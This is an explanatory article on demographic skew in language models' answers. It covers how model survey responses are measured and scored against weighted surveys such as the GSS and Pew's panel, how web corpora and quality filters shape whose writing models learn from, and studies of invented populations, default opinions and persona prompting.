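# Demographic skew in language models and fine-tuning on representative surveys as a correction

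## What does it mean for a model's answers to be demographically skewed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of text. People ask these models for facts, opinions and predictions about the public, and the answers often match the views or circumstances of some groups better than those of others. Demographic skew is a systematic difference between the people a model's outputs describe or resemble and the actual population. A common complaint is that the skew favours people who are richer, male and heavily online, because they write more of the internet text that models learn from. One proposed correction is survey fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further until it reproduces the answers that real respondents gave to a representative survey such as the US General Social Survey.

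That complaint combines four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that certain people wrote most of the text, that the model's answers resemble those people's views, that the text causes the resemblance, and that fine-tuning on survey data would correct it.

Skew matters because people act on the answers. Pollsters can test a questionnaire on a model before they pay for interviews. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, envision using models for pilot tests and for early hints about which groups a survey should over-sample, with humans still answering the real survey. Market researchers and policy staff also have reason to use models, because a simulated public is cheap and replies within minutes. If that public is richer or younger than the real one, the error carries over into prices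 or policies, with no real respondents to contradict it.

Ordinary users encounter this skew in a less visible form. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that a question of opinion has no correct answer, so any reply, even a refusal, carries some opinion that may shape the user's own. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups. They found that 43 percent dealt with advice, including medical, hiring and educational advice, and 23 percent with simulating human behaviour.

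### From training text to a survey answer

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. The training software splits documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives the model the start of a passage, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model's probabilities reflect the habits of the people who wrote the text, roughly in proportion to how much each of them wrote. Someone who posts every day therefore influences the model more than someone who never posts, and nothing in the prediction task corrects for that.

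Given a question, a base model may continue with a second question, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers therefore use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters, or software that stands in for raters, then score competing answers, and more training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Far fewer people take part in post-training than wrote the training text. Santurkar and colleagues count internet users, paid crowdworkers and the designers themselves among those who shape a model's opinions. Skew in an assistant's answers therefore does not by itself prove that the training text was skewed.

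Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Most post-training is fine-tuning in this sense, and so is survey fine-tuning, which uses survey results in place of the example answers.

The older method of putting a survey question to a language model uses the model's probabilities directly. The researcher types out the question with lettered options, ends with the word "Answer:" and records the probability of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues did this with 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Instructed to answer as a Democrat, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, returned log probabilities of −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two options. Raising *e* to each of these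 powers and rescaling the results to sum to one gives about 55 percent, 45 percent and practically nothing for the other two. These shares are the model's response distribution. The human equivalent is the share of people who chose each option.

This method suits base models, which follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be reliable. It is less reliable for assistants. An assistant may open its reply with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token is not an option letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) also shows a chat model giving a written answer that differed from the option its first-token probabilities favoured.

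Researchers can instead let the model write its answer, repeat the request and count the results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five repeats per question. But repeated requests can produce little variety, as they did in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) when the model was asked for a single travel destination. One request for the full distribution of preferences yielded 34 or 35 different destinations. Researchers can also request a full distribution for a survey question. For example, a model asked how much a group trusts vaccines can give percentages for four levels of trust, such as 70, 20, 5 and 5.

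The method used to get answers from a model changes the findings. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers. Percentages stated by the models came closest to the response distributions of real subgroups. First-token probabilities were sensitive to how the options were presented. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced letters with full wording, agreement between the versions reached only 0.27 for the largest models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.74 when software forced the model to write one valid option.

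In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to answer for particular countries and compared the option with the highest token probability to the option with the highest stated percentage. The two differed on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so a claim that a model is skewed means little without the method used to question the model. The researchers interpret stated percentages as showing what a model has learned about a group, and token probabilities as showing how it behaves in use. If so, a pollster who wants a forecast has reason to prefer the percentages, but token probabilities better reflect what a chatbot's users get.

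### Three different kinds of skew

Sen and colleagues call representativeness a "suitcase word", a borrowed term for a widely used word with several meanings. Of the papers they reviewed, 29 percent concluded that models are representative, 34 percent that they are partly representative, and 32 percent that they are not. Part of that disagreement probably comes from papers using the same word for different measurements.

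The people a model invents can be demographically skewed. Suppose someone asks a model for a thousand fictional American adults, each with an age, a sex, a job and a household income. If 650 are men, the model over-produces men, because census figures put the sexes close to even. This check only requires counting and doesn't involve opinions. The same kind of skew affects case studies, test customers and simulation characters that the model writes.

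Skew can also appear in the opinions a model gives by default, when the prompt contains only the question and doesn't specify who is answering. Researchers compare the resulting response distribution with those of the whole public and of each group. Santurkar and colleagues, who call the match "representativeness", made the comparison for 60 US groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. A model whose answers are closest to those of high earners may still differ greatly from them. The resemblance also doesn't show that high earners wrote its training text, since people with different incomes can hold the same opinion and each person belongs to many groups. No model can match every group by default. Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, for example, so a default answer that moves toward one party generally moves away from the other.

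Finally, a model can be skewed in the sense that, when asked to speak for particular groups, it predicts some groups' answers well and others' badly. Researchers ask it to do so with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, sex and income. Santurkar and colleagues used three forms: a previous survey question with the answer already filled in, a short self-description in the first person, and a plain instruction to answer as a member of the group. For somebody in the southern United States, Suh and colleagues write the self-description as "I currently reside in the South." The model's distribution of answers is then compared with the group's real answers. Because each group gets a separate prompt, a model could in principle do well for both Democrats and Republicans.

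A model can have one of these three kinds of skew without the others. It might lean toward one party by default and still predict accurately how the other party's supporters would answer. Another model might match the national average by default but produce a caricature when told to answer as an 80-year-old widow. A model might do both tasks well and still make the engineers in its fiction mostly men. This matters for correcting skew, because training a model to answer accurately for named groups won't necessarily change the people it invents when the prompt doesn't name a group.

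A persona prompt also differs from personalisation, in which the model replies *to* a member of a group instead of answering as one. Sen and colleagues distinguish the two and find that researchers study personalisation more often in most settings, with simulation the main exception.

### Surveys, weights and census totals

All these comparisons need reliable data on the population, which a large number of respondents does not guarantee. A poll open to anyone on a website can collect a million answers and still describe only the people who visit that site and like polls. Good surveys start from a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The US Census Bureau, which runs the American Community Survey (ACS), says each address has about a 1-in-480 chance of selection in a given month, or roughly 1 in 40 over a year. Statisticians can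 use these known chances to calculate how many households each sampled household represents, which is about 40 for a household that had a 1-in-40 chance.

Many people selected for a survey never respond, and those who do differ from those who don't. Statisticians compensate by giving each respondent a survey weight, which is the number of people that respondent counts as, set so that the weighted sample matches census totals. If half of a population are women but 600 of 1,000 respondents are, counting each woman as 0.83 of a respondent and each man as 1.25 brings both groups to about 500. The weighted share for an answer is the total weight of the people who gave it divided by the total weight of all respondents.

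Real surveys have to match the population on many traits at once, usually through a technique called raking. The statistician adjusts respondents' weights to match the population totals for sex, then age, then education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the statistician repeats the cycle until every trait fits.

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked US adults about their attitudes and circumstances since 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs it with funding mainly from the National Science Foundation. Its subjects include civil liberties, crime, national spending and psychological well-being, according to NORC's *About the GSS*. NORC avoids changing the wording of old questions so that answers remain comparable across decades. One randomly chosen adult in each sampled household takes part. Up to 2018, interviews were face to face;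 in the 2022 and 2024 rounds, people could answer face to face, on the web or, if necessary, by telephone, according to NORC's *What’s New in 2024*. *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) reports 3,309 completed surveys in the main sample of the 2024 round.

NORC adjusts the GSS weights by raking, so that the sample matches government figures for region, marital status, Hispanic origin, education, birth inside or outside the United States, sex, race and age. Wells, Seeskin and Ihde (2024) show in *Post-stratification Weights for GSS 1972-2022* that NORC's older weights overstated the share of women by two to five percentage points in 19 of 32 survey years and regularly understated the share of people born abroad. Most attitudes hardly changed under the new weights, and 122 of 179 variables showed no large shift in any year.

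The American Trends Panel (ATP) is the Pew Research Center's standing panel of roughly 10,000 US adults, and the source of most of the opinion data that researchers use to test models. Pew created it in 2014. Pew now draws addresses at random from the Postal Service's list and invites one adult from each household, and nobody can volunteer, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Panelists answer surveys on many subjects over the years, online or by telephone. A single survey often goes to about half of them, and 5,166 people answered the August 2026 survey. The weights for that survey cover age, sex, education, race, party, religion, confirmed 2024 vote and frequency of internet use, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Weighting by internet use is helpful because models are suspected of reflecting the views of people who are always online.

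The ACS collects facts about people and households, such as jobs, schooling and whether a family owns its home. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Questions About the Survey*, it goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year, the law requires a reply, and it replaced the long form that some households used to receive with the ten-yearly census. Researchers can compare the people a model invents directly with ACS data. The ACS also supplies population totals for weighting opinion surveys, including the ATP's totals for age, sex, education and race.

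Censuses don't record opinions, so weights can match a survey's sample to the population only on the traits used for weighting. Neither the GSS nor the ATP weights on income, so comparisons between rich and poor rely on weighting by education and other traits correlated with income. The GSS also has other weaknesses as a training target.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually want a single number for the gap between the human and model response distributions on the same question. The most common choice is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It measures what share of responses must move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn one distribution into the other.

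This measure is useful because it accounts for how far apart the answers are. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step off, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps off. A measure that ignores the order of the options would score both models as equally wrong.

For *n* ordered options the calculation uses running totals. Let F₁ be the share of people who chose option 1, F₂ the share who chose option 1 or 2, and so on, and let G₁, G₂ and the rest be the same totals for the model. Then

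W = ( |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₙ₋₁ − Gₙ₋₁| ) / (n − 1)

Dividing by *n* − 1, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the result between 0 (the answers are identical) and 1 (everybody is at one end and the model is at the other). An invented question about how worried people are about losing their job can serve as an example.

| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
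|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fairly worried | 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Not very worried | 35% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Not at all worried | 15% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.60. Because the model errs toward worry at every point, this sum means that its average answer is 0.6 of a step more worried than the average person's. Dividing the sum by three gives a distance of 0.20.

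The model passes a check that compares only the most popular answer, because that answer is "fairly worried" for both the people and the model. But half of the people are worried to some degree, compared with 80 percent of the model's simulated public, so a ministry that used the model's figures to budget for retraining would badly overestimate the demand. The two checks also agree poorly for other invented models.

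| Model's shares on the four options | Same most popular answer as the people? | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 15, 5 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0, 100, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 10, 36, 39, 15 | No | 0.01 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | No single favourite | 0.08 |

The model in the third row is almost perfect but fails the popularity check, while the one in the second row passes despite showing no variety of opinion. Real systems show the same conflict. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models trained on different communities' text. On a set of Pew questions, it picked the wrong top answer 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for ordinary prompting. But its average Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 obtained by spreading the probability evenly over the options.

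Many papers report an alignment score instead of a distance. The score is one minus the distance, averaged over all questions, so the job-loss example would score 0.80. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation, because "refused" has no place on an ordered scale. Answers with no order, such as a choice between candidates, need another measure, commonly total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

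The even spread in the last row of the table contains no information about anybody, yet it beats the model in the first row, because a flat guess is never very far from a public whose opinions are spread out. Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their survey answers matched the percentages given by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. Mongolia came second, level with Western countries, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, which made them easy to match without any information about Mongolia.

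## Whose writing ends up in the training text?

The claim that richer, male and heavily online people wrote most of the training text is hard to check directly, because nobody has a list of who wrote it. Web pages rarely state the writer's age or income, and a corpus (a collection of training text) can hold hundreds of millions of pages. Researchers can instead examine how the text is selected. A person has to be online and write something public. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has to visit the site. The page then has to pass the developer's filters, and the developer chooses how heavily to weight its source. Each step can raise or lower a group's share of the text, and the steps don't all favour the same groups.

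### Who is online, and who posts

In 2023, 95 percent of American adults used the internet, according to Pew figures reposted by the chart site Voronoi. The share was 94 percent among men and 96 percent among women, but 88 percent among people aged 65 and over and 87 percent in households with incomes under $30,000. In 2000, only 14 percent of the older group and 34 percent of the low-income group were online, so the oldest web pages come from a much narrower public than recent ones. Home broadband access still varies widely by income. Digital Scholarship (2024), a publisher of research bibliographies, quotes Pew's finding that 95 percent of adults in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had it, against 57 percent in households with less than $30,000. This gap probably affects writing more than reading, since it is hard to produce a long article or a website on a phone.

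The usual complaint is partly wrong about how income relates to spending a lot of time online. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports, for each of four platforms, the share of US adults who visit it every day.

| Visit daily | Men | Women | Lower income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44% | 60% | 58% | 45% |
| YouTube | 58% | 39% | 53% | 43% |
| TikTok | 19% | 28% | 31% | 14% |
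| X | 15% | 6% | 10% | 11% |

Lower-income adults use Facebook, YouTube and TikTok more than higher-income adults do, while use of X barely differs by income. But little of this activity reaches a public web crawl, because YouTube and TikTok carry mostly video and much of Facebook requires a login. X is more text-based, and its users tend to be young. In a survey that ended in June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 31 percent of adults under 30 used it, compared with 7 percent of those 65 and over.

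The users of Reddit, a site of public discussion boards, fit the complaint better. Gottfried and Park found that 26 percent of adults use it. The share is about four in ten among college graduates and 15 percent among people with a high school diploma or less, and it is higher among men than women. The available income figures are older. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* reports that 26 percent of people with incomes above $75,000 used Reddit, against 10 percent of those below $30,000. Its overall figure of 18 percent matches Pew's figure for 2021.

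These surveys count everyone who uses a site, including people who only read it. Writers are a smaller group, and a few of them write a great deal. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research on Wikipedia showing that, although anyone may edit the site, a relatively small number of people produce most of its content. There are few rural editors, and a gender gap among editors persists despite efforts to close it.

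### Which sites the crawlers collect

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examines one of them, C4, which contains 156 billion tokens from 365 million pages and which Google used to train its T5 models. Google's patent archive supplied more text than any other site. Wikipedia, newspapers and open-access scientific journals were also among the top 25 sources, a list that overlapped little with the web's most visited sites. People who write for a living, such as patent attorneys and reporters, are therefore much more heavily represented in C4 than people who just spend a lot of time online.

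The same researchers looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted and found that 51.3 percent were in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many. Some of that imbalance may be artificial, because companies often host their sites in foreign data centres.

Reddit users have influenced training text partly by choosing which web pages it includes. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues analysed an open replica of this dataset, OpenWebText, and found that 1 percent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were under 30. Reddit's users chose these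 pages, but professional journalists wrote many of them. Journalists are also an unrepresentative group. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population but 17 percent of newsroom staff.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closer to identifying authors. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page such as "about me" or "about us", and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Someone paid to write an insurance company's page writes in the company's voice, and the text may show no trace of that person's income or sex.

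### Which pages pass the filters

Raw web text is full of menus, spam, duplicates and pornography, so developers filter it. Some early filters were crude. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. To find out whose pages this removed, Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It also targeted sexual content poorly. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

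OpenAI used a different method for GPT-3 in 2020. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages. It then sampled web pages according to how closely they resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this test because they share a genre but come from different neighbourhoods, each described by census data.

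The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, on 968 of the schools. The average quality score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, every 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or every doubling of home values. On the published coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, would score about 11 points higher than a school in a wholly rural county where those figures are 20 percent and $150,000. Still, all the factors in the regression together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones.

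The subject of an article mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles with first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower. The score was unrelated to accuracy, since reliable and unreliable news sites received the same range of scores.

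Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran ten published filters on their 10.3 million websites. One filter scores pages by their resemblance to Reddit-linked pages. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth of all pages would preserve 43 percent of game developers' pages. Removing only the bottom tenth would cut 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and 26 percent of realtors'. Realtors and home inspectors aren't poor, so the subject of their pages explains these losses better than their income does.

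*AboutMe* also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five of the quality classifiers and language models tested, but that a country's gross domestic product had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. One set of filtering rules removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals', although the researchers had expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. Filters meant to keep only English text had a clearer geographical effect. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Eastern Asia mix English with other languages.

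The filtering studies are therefore evidence that filters favour the subjects and formal style of news, reference works and software writing. Educated people in cities write more of that kind of text, which gives them an advantage. The evidence that filters favour writers because they are rich is much weaker.

### Newer filters, data mixes and disclosure

By 2025, developers of open corpora were selecting pages for their educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the method behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used example. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rated the educational value of sample pages. A classifier trained to reproduce those ratings then scored the pages of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Requiring a score of at least 3 removes about nine tenths of the text and leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while requiring at least 2 removes about two thirds and leaves 5.4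 trillion.

This filter has a large effect on dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Their software classified 0.03 percent of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of that share. Of the 16 filters they tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White mainstream English. They suspect that the choice of sources matters even more. Most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, but the web contains few such transcripts.

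Strict filtering does not necessarily make the remaining text safer. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested quality classifiers on web text and found that most of the harmful content remained. Developers use these filters because the resulting models do better on tests. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, compared models trained on different mixtures of web text and chose 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM, a corpus with more conversational writing. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on exam-style questions, and those trained on DCLM scored higher on some tests of common sense. A corpus that represents the public has no obvious advantage on either kind of test.

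When developers mix sources, they can also give a small one more weight than its size would justify by repeating it many times during training. According to Dodge and colleagues, about 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix was filtered Common Crawl text, 22 percent was an expanded collection of Reddit-linked pages, 16 percent was books and 3 percent was English Wikipedia. Someone who wrote for a heavily weighted source influenced the model more than someone who wrote as much elsewhere.

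Licensed and synthetic text further weaken the link between the population and the corpus. Licensed text comes from publishers and platforms that sell access, so each deal adds weight to one outlet's writers. Synthetic text has no human author, but it can pass on the skew of the language model that generated it. Conversations with chatbots are another possible source. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that those who placed themselves low on the social ladder used chatbots less often. Their requests were longer, though, averaging 27 words against 18 for those who placed themselves near the top. A developer who trained on these conversations would therefore get fewer requests from poorer people but more words in each.

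Leading developers disclose little about how much text they use from each source. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the developers had not released them. Lucy and colleagues report that filtering is sometimes described too vaguely to replicate and sometimes not described at all. Researchers use open corpora as substitutes, some of which imitate commercial ones, but they can't confirm how close the resemblance is.

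### How small gaps compound

Modest differences at each step can produce a large difference at the end. Suppose a country has two groups of 1,000 people each, and everyone who posts writes one post.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Online | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |
| Of those, post publicly | 95 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| Posts that survive the filter | 57 (60%) | 16 (40%) |

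Group A supplies 57 of the 73 surviving posts, or about 78 percent of the text, although the groups are the same size. No single step favours it by more than two to one, but the advantages multiply to about 3.6 to one.

In this example, raising group B's internet access to group A's level would alone reduce group A's share only to 75 percent. If the filter alone were changed to treat both groups equally, the share would fall to 70 percent, and if only the rates of posting were equal, it would fall to 64 percent. Even if all three gaps closed, the developer could restore the imbalance by repeating sources in which group A is over-represented.

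Real gaps don't always favor the same group, as the figures for daily Facebook use show. People also differ in how much they write. If each poster in group B wrote twice as much as each poster in group A, group A's share would be 64 percent instead of 78. The real figures can't simply replace the invented ones, because researchers measured the steps in different years and for different groups: Pew by income, Dodge and colleagues by dialect, and Lucy and colleagues by occupation.

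### From authors to answers

Most of these studies infer who wrote the text. Both dialect studies used the same classifier, which is often wrong. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check C4 pages that it had labelled African American Language with at least 90 percent confidence, and the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The school newspaper study relied on neighbourhoods, so a poor student at a school in a rich suburb counted as a writer from a rich area. *AboutMe* used people's descriptions of themselves, but it covered only those who had a website and chose to write one, and it left out race and gender because few people state them.

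Text about a group, or in its style, also often comes from outside the group. The native speakers judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those texts seemed to be machine-generated, and others came from companies that imitated the dialect in advertisements. Adding more such text would raise the dialect's share of the corpus without adding anything its speakers wrote. Similarly, a corpus can contain thousands of newspaper articles about poverty but very little writing by poor people.

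Even an exact count of authors would not predict a model's opinions. If one group wrote 78 percent of the text, its views would not necessarily appear in 78 percent of the answers, because a patent or a product description contains no opinion on gun control. A base model's predictions also depend on the passage it is continuing. Given the opening of a rural church newsletter, it assigns more probability to what such newsletters usually contain, even if they are rare in the corpus. A survey question alone provides no such context, and post-training can change the default answer again.

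## Which groups do models resemble, and which do they get wrong?

Since authorship doesn't predict a model's answers, researchers compare the answers directly with census and survey data. A common complaint is that models favour people who are rich, male and always online. Some tests support this more than others, depending on whether the model is inventing people, giving opinions by default or answering for a named group.

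### The people a model invents

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, to draw random samples of the US population in 2020. Each invented person had a sex, an age, a race, a level of education, an income and an urban or rural home. One list of invented people could be a fluke, so the researchers had the model produce 30 samples of 200 people each. They then checked whether the real figure lay inside the range that covered about 95 percent of the samples. The real figures came from the 2020 census for sex, age and race, and from the Census Bureau's ACS for the other traits. One of the samples looked like this:

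| | Invented people | US population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 50.9% |
| Median age | 38 | 38.8 |
| White | 44% | 57.8% |
| Black | 21% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 14% | 5.9% |
| No high school diploma | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 33.5% | 30.4% |

The model gets the balance of the sexes almost right. The share of women was the same in all ten batches of invented people that the researchers compared, whereas random draws from a real population would have varied. The model probably defaults to an even split, which is close to the truth for sex but would be wrong for most other traits.

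The adults the model invented are too young, even though their ages seem to match the census median of 38.8. The census median includes children, so the median for adults alone is well over 38.8, and the model invented nobody under 18. It also invented nobody over 70, which leaves out the oldest Americans.

White people made up less than half of the model's sample, and the shares of Black and Asian people were far too high, although a corpus written mostly by white Americans might suggest the opposite error. Chance can't explain the figure for Black people. If the true share in the model's population were 21 percent, most random samples of 200 would fall between about 15 and 27 percent, above the census figure of 12. Missing information can't explain the errors either, since Zhou and colleagues report that the model made them even where it had accurate information about the population.

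On education, the model's main error was leaving out most of the people who never finished school. It also produced slightly too many graduates.

The model's invented population has too few people at both ends of the income range, especially the poor end. This doesn't support the common complaint's clearest prediction, that models overrepresent the rich. Ten percent of the invented people had incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 11.7 percent in the ACS figures, and only 3 percent had less than $15,000, compared with 9.9 percent. Nearly half fell between $35,000 and $75,000, about twice the ACS share. These comparisons are rough because the ACS shares the researchers report add up to only 78.5 percent, so some of them must be too low. But raising those shares would not give the model too many rich people.

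Some of these gaps depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. The invented population included American Indians and people of two or more races at a temperature of 1, but not at 0.5 or 0. This happens because if a group makes up 1 percent of a population, membership is never the most probable answer for any one person, so a model that always picks the most probable answer will never invent a member.

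Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and GPT-4, the stronger model they tried, did no better. Both models are now old, and current ones may not share the same errors.

It is also unusual to ask a model for a list of survey respondents. People more often ask for a story or a script, and then the even balance of men and women can disappear. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* with eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. They chose 22 roles: 12 occupations, such as engineer and secretary, and 10 domestic tasks, such as caring for the elderly.

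The researchers first asked each model who usually performs a role in a given country. They scored the answers from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). In a separate request, they asked for a film, podcast, video or image that featured a person from that country in that role, without mentioning gender. A male protagonist scored −2, a female one +2, and one of unspecified gender 0. For comparison, 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States answered the first question. Only 30 were American, but their answers about occupations had a correlation of 0.95 with official US statistics.

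When asked directly, the five general-purpose models mostly agreed with the people surveyed (average correlation 0.81). But in the generated media, scores for all eight models fell by an average of 0.72 points toward men. If both sets of scores were based on protagonists' gender, this would be equivalent to replacing 18 women with men in every 100 stories. Part of the drop occurs because the stories were scored more crudely, with only three possible values. About three quarters of it remained when the researchers converted the direct answers to the same three values. Six of the eight models shifted significantly toward men.

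A model can give an accurate answer about who does a job and still generate mostly male characters in that job. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the generated media resemble the population less than they resemble existing film and television, where about three quarters of characters are male.

This male skew was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but it was much smaller and no longer significant when the researchers wrote their prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria in English. Kazemi and colleagues also cite earlier audits in Western settings in which models over-represented women, on average, when writing stories and personas. A developer who tested only English stories could conclude that the skew had been fixed, or even reversed, while users in Hindi still got mostly men.

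### The opinions a model gives by default

The best-known study of default opinions is now dated. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Some were base models, such as OpenAI's davinci, while others, such as text-davinci-003, had gone through post-training on human feedback.

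Their dataset, OpinionQA, took its questions from 15 ATP surveys and became a standard test. It covers 23 broad topics, from guns and privacy to personal relationships. The researchers scored how well each model's default answers aligned with those of the public and of the 60 groups. The main results held when they reworded the prompts or reordered the answer options.

No model matched the public well. The 60 groups were also scored against the whole public, and even the least typical group came closer than any model did. On most topics, models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

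The base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. This fits poorly with the common complaint that models reflect rich and heavily online writers, whose influence should be easiest to see in base models because they have learned only from text, mostly from the internet. The finding doesn't prove that poorer Americans wrote the text, and the resemblance could have come from answers spread almost evenly across the options, as in the case of Mongolia.

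Unlike base models, models tuned on human feedback resembled liberal, educated and higher-income respondents. They also tended to be less like the public as a whole, although the tuning was meant to bring models closer to what people want. For example, text-davinci-003 matched the public less well than davinci, an older base model.

Part of the problem was that text-davinci-003 reproduced one side's most common answer and left out nearly all the disagreement within that side. When asked about Joe Biden, it put more than 99 percent of its probability on approval. A liberal lean alone can't explain this, since any large group of Democrats includes some who disapprove of a Democratic president.

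Every model, base or tuned, represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. The first two groups overlap heavily, so the results for widowed people may mostly reflect age. The poor representation of older people matters in practice because they make up a considerable share of the public and an even larger share of voters.

A model's politics also varied by topic. The text-davinci models that gave liberal answers overall gave conservative ones about religion, a difference that an average score doesn't show. When Santurkar and colleagues added persona prompts, most models moved modestly closer to the named group, but the groups that models had represented badly were still badly represented.

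### The answers a model gives for a named group

Newer studies mostly ask models to answer as particular people would, since that is how pollsters and market researchers would use them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Persona prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

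The models did worse than a baseline that assumes every group gives the survey's average answer. This baseline is harder to beat than it seems because many groups differ only slightly from the average.

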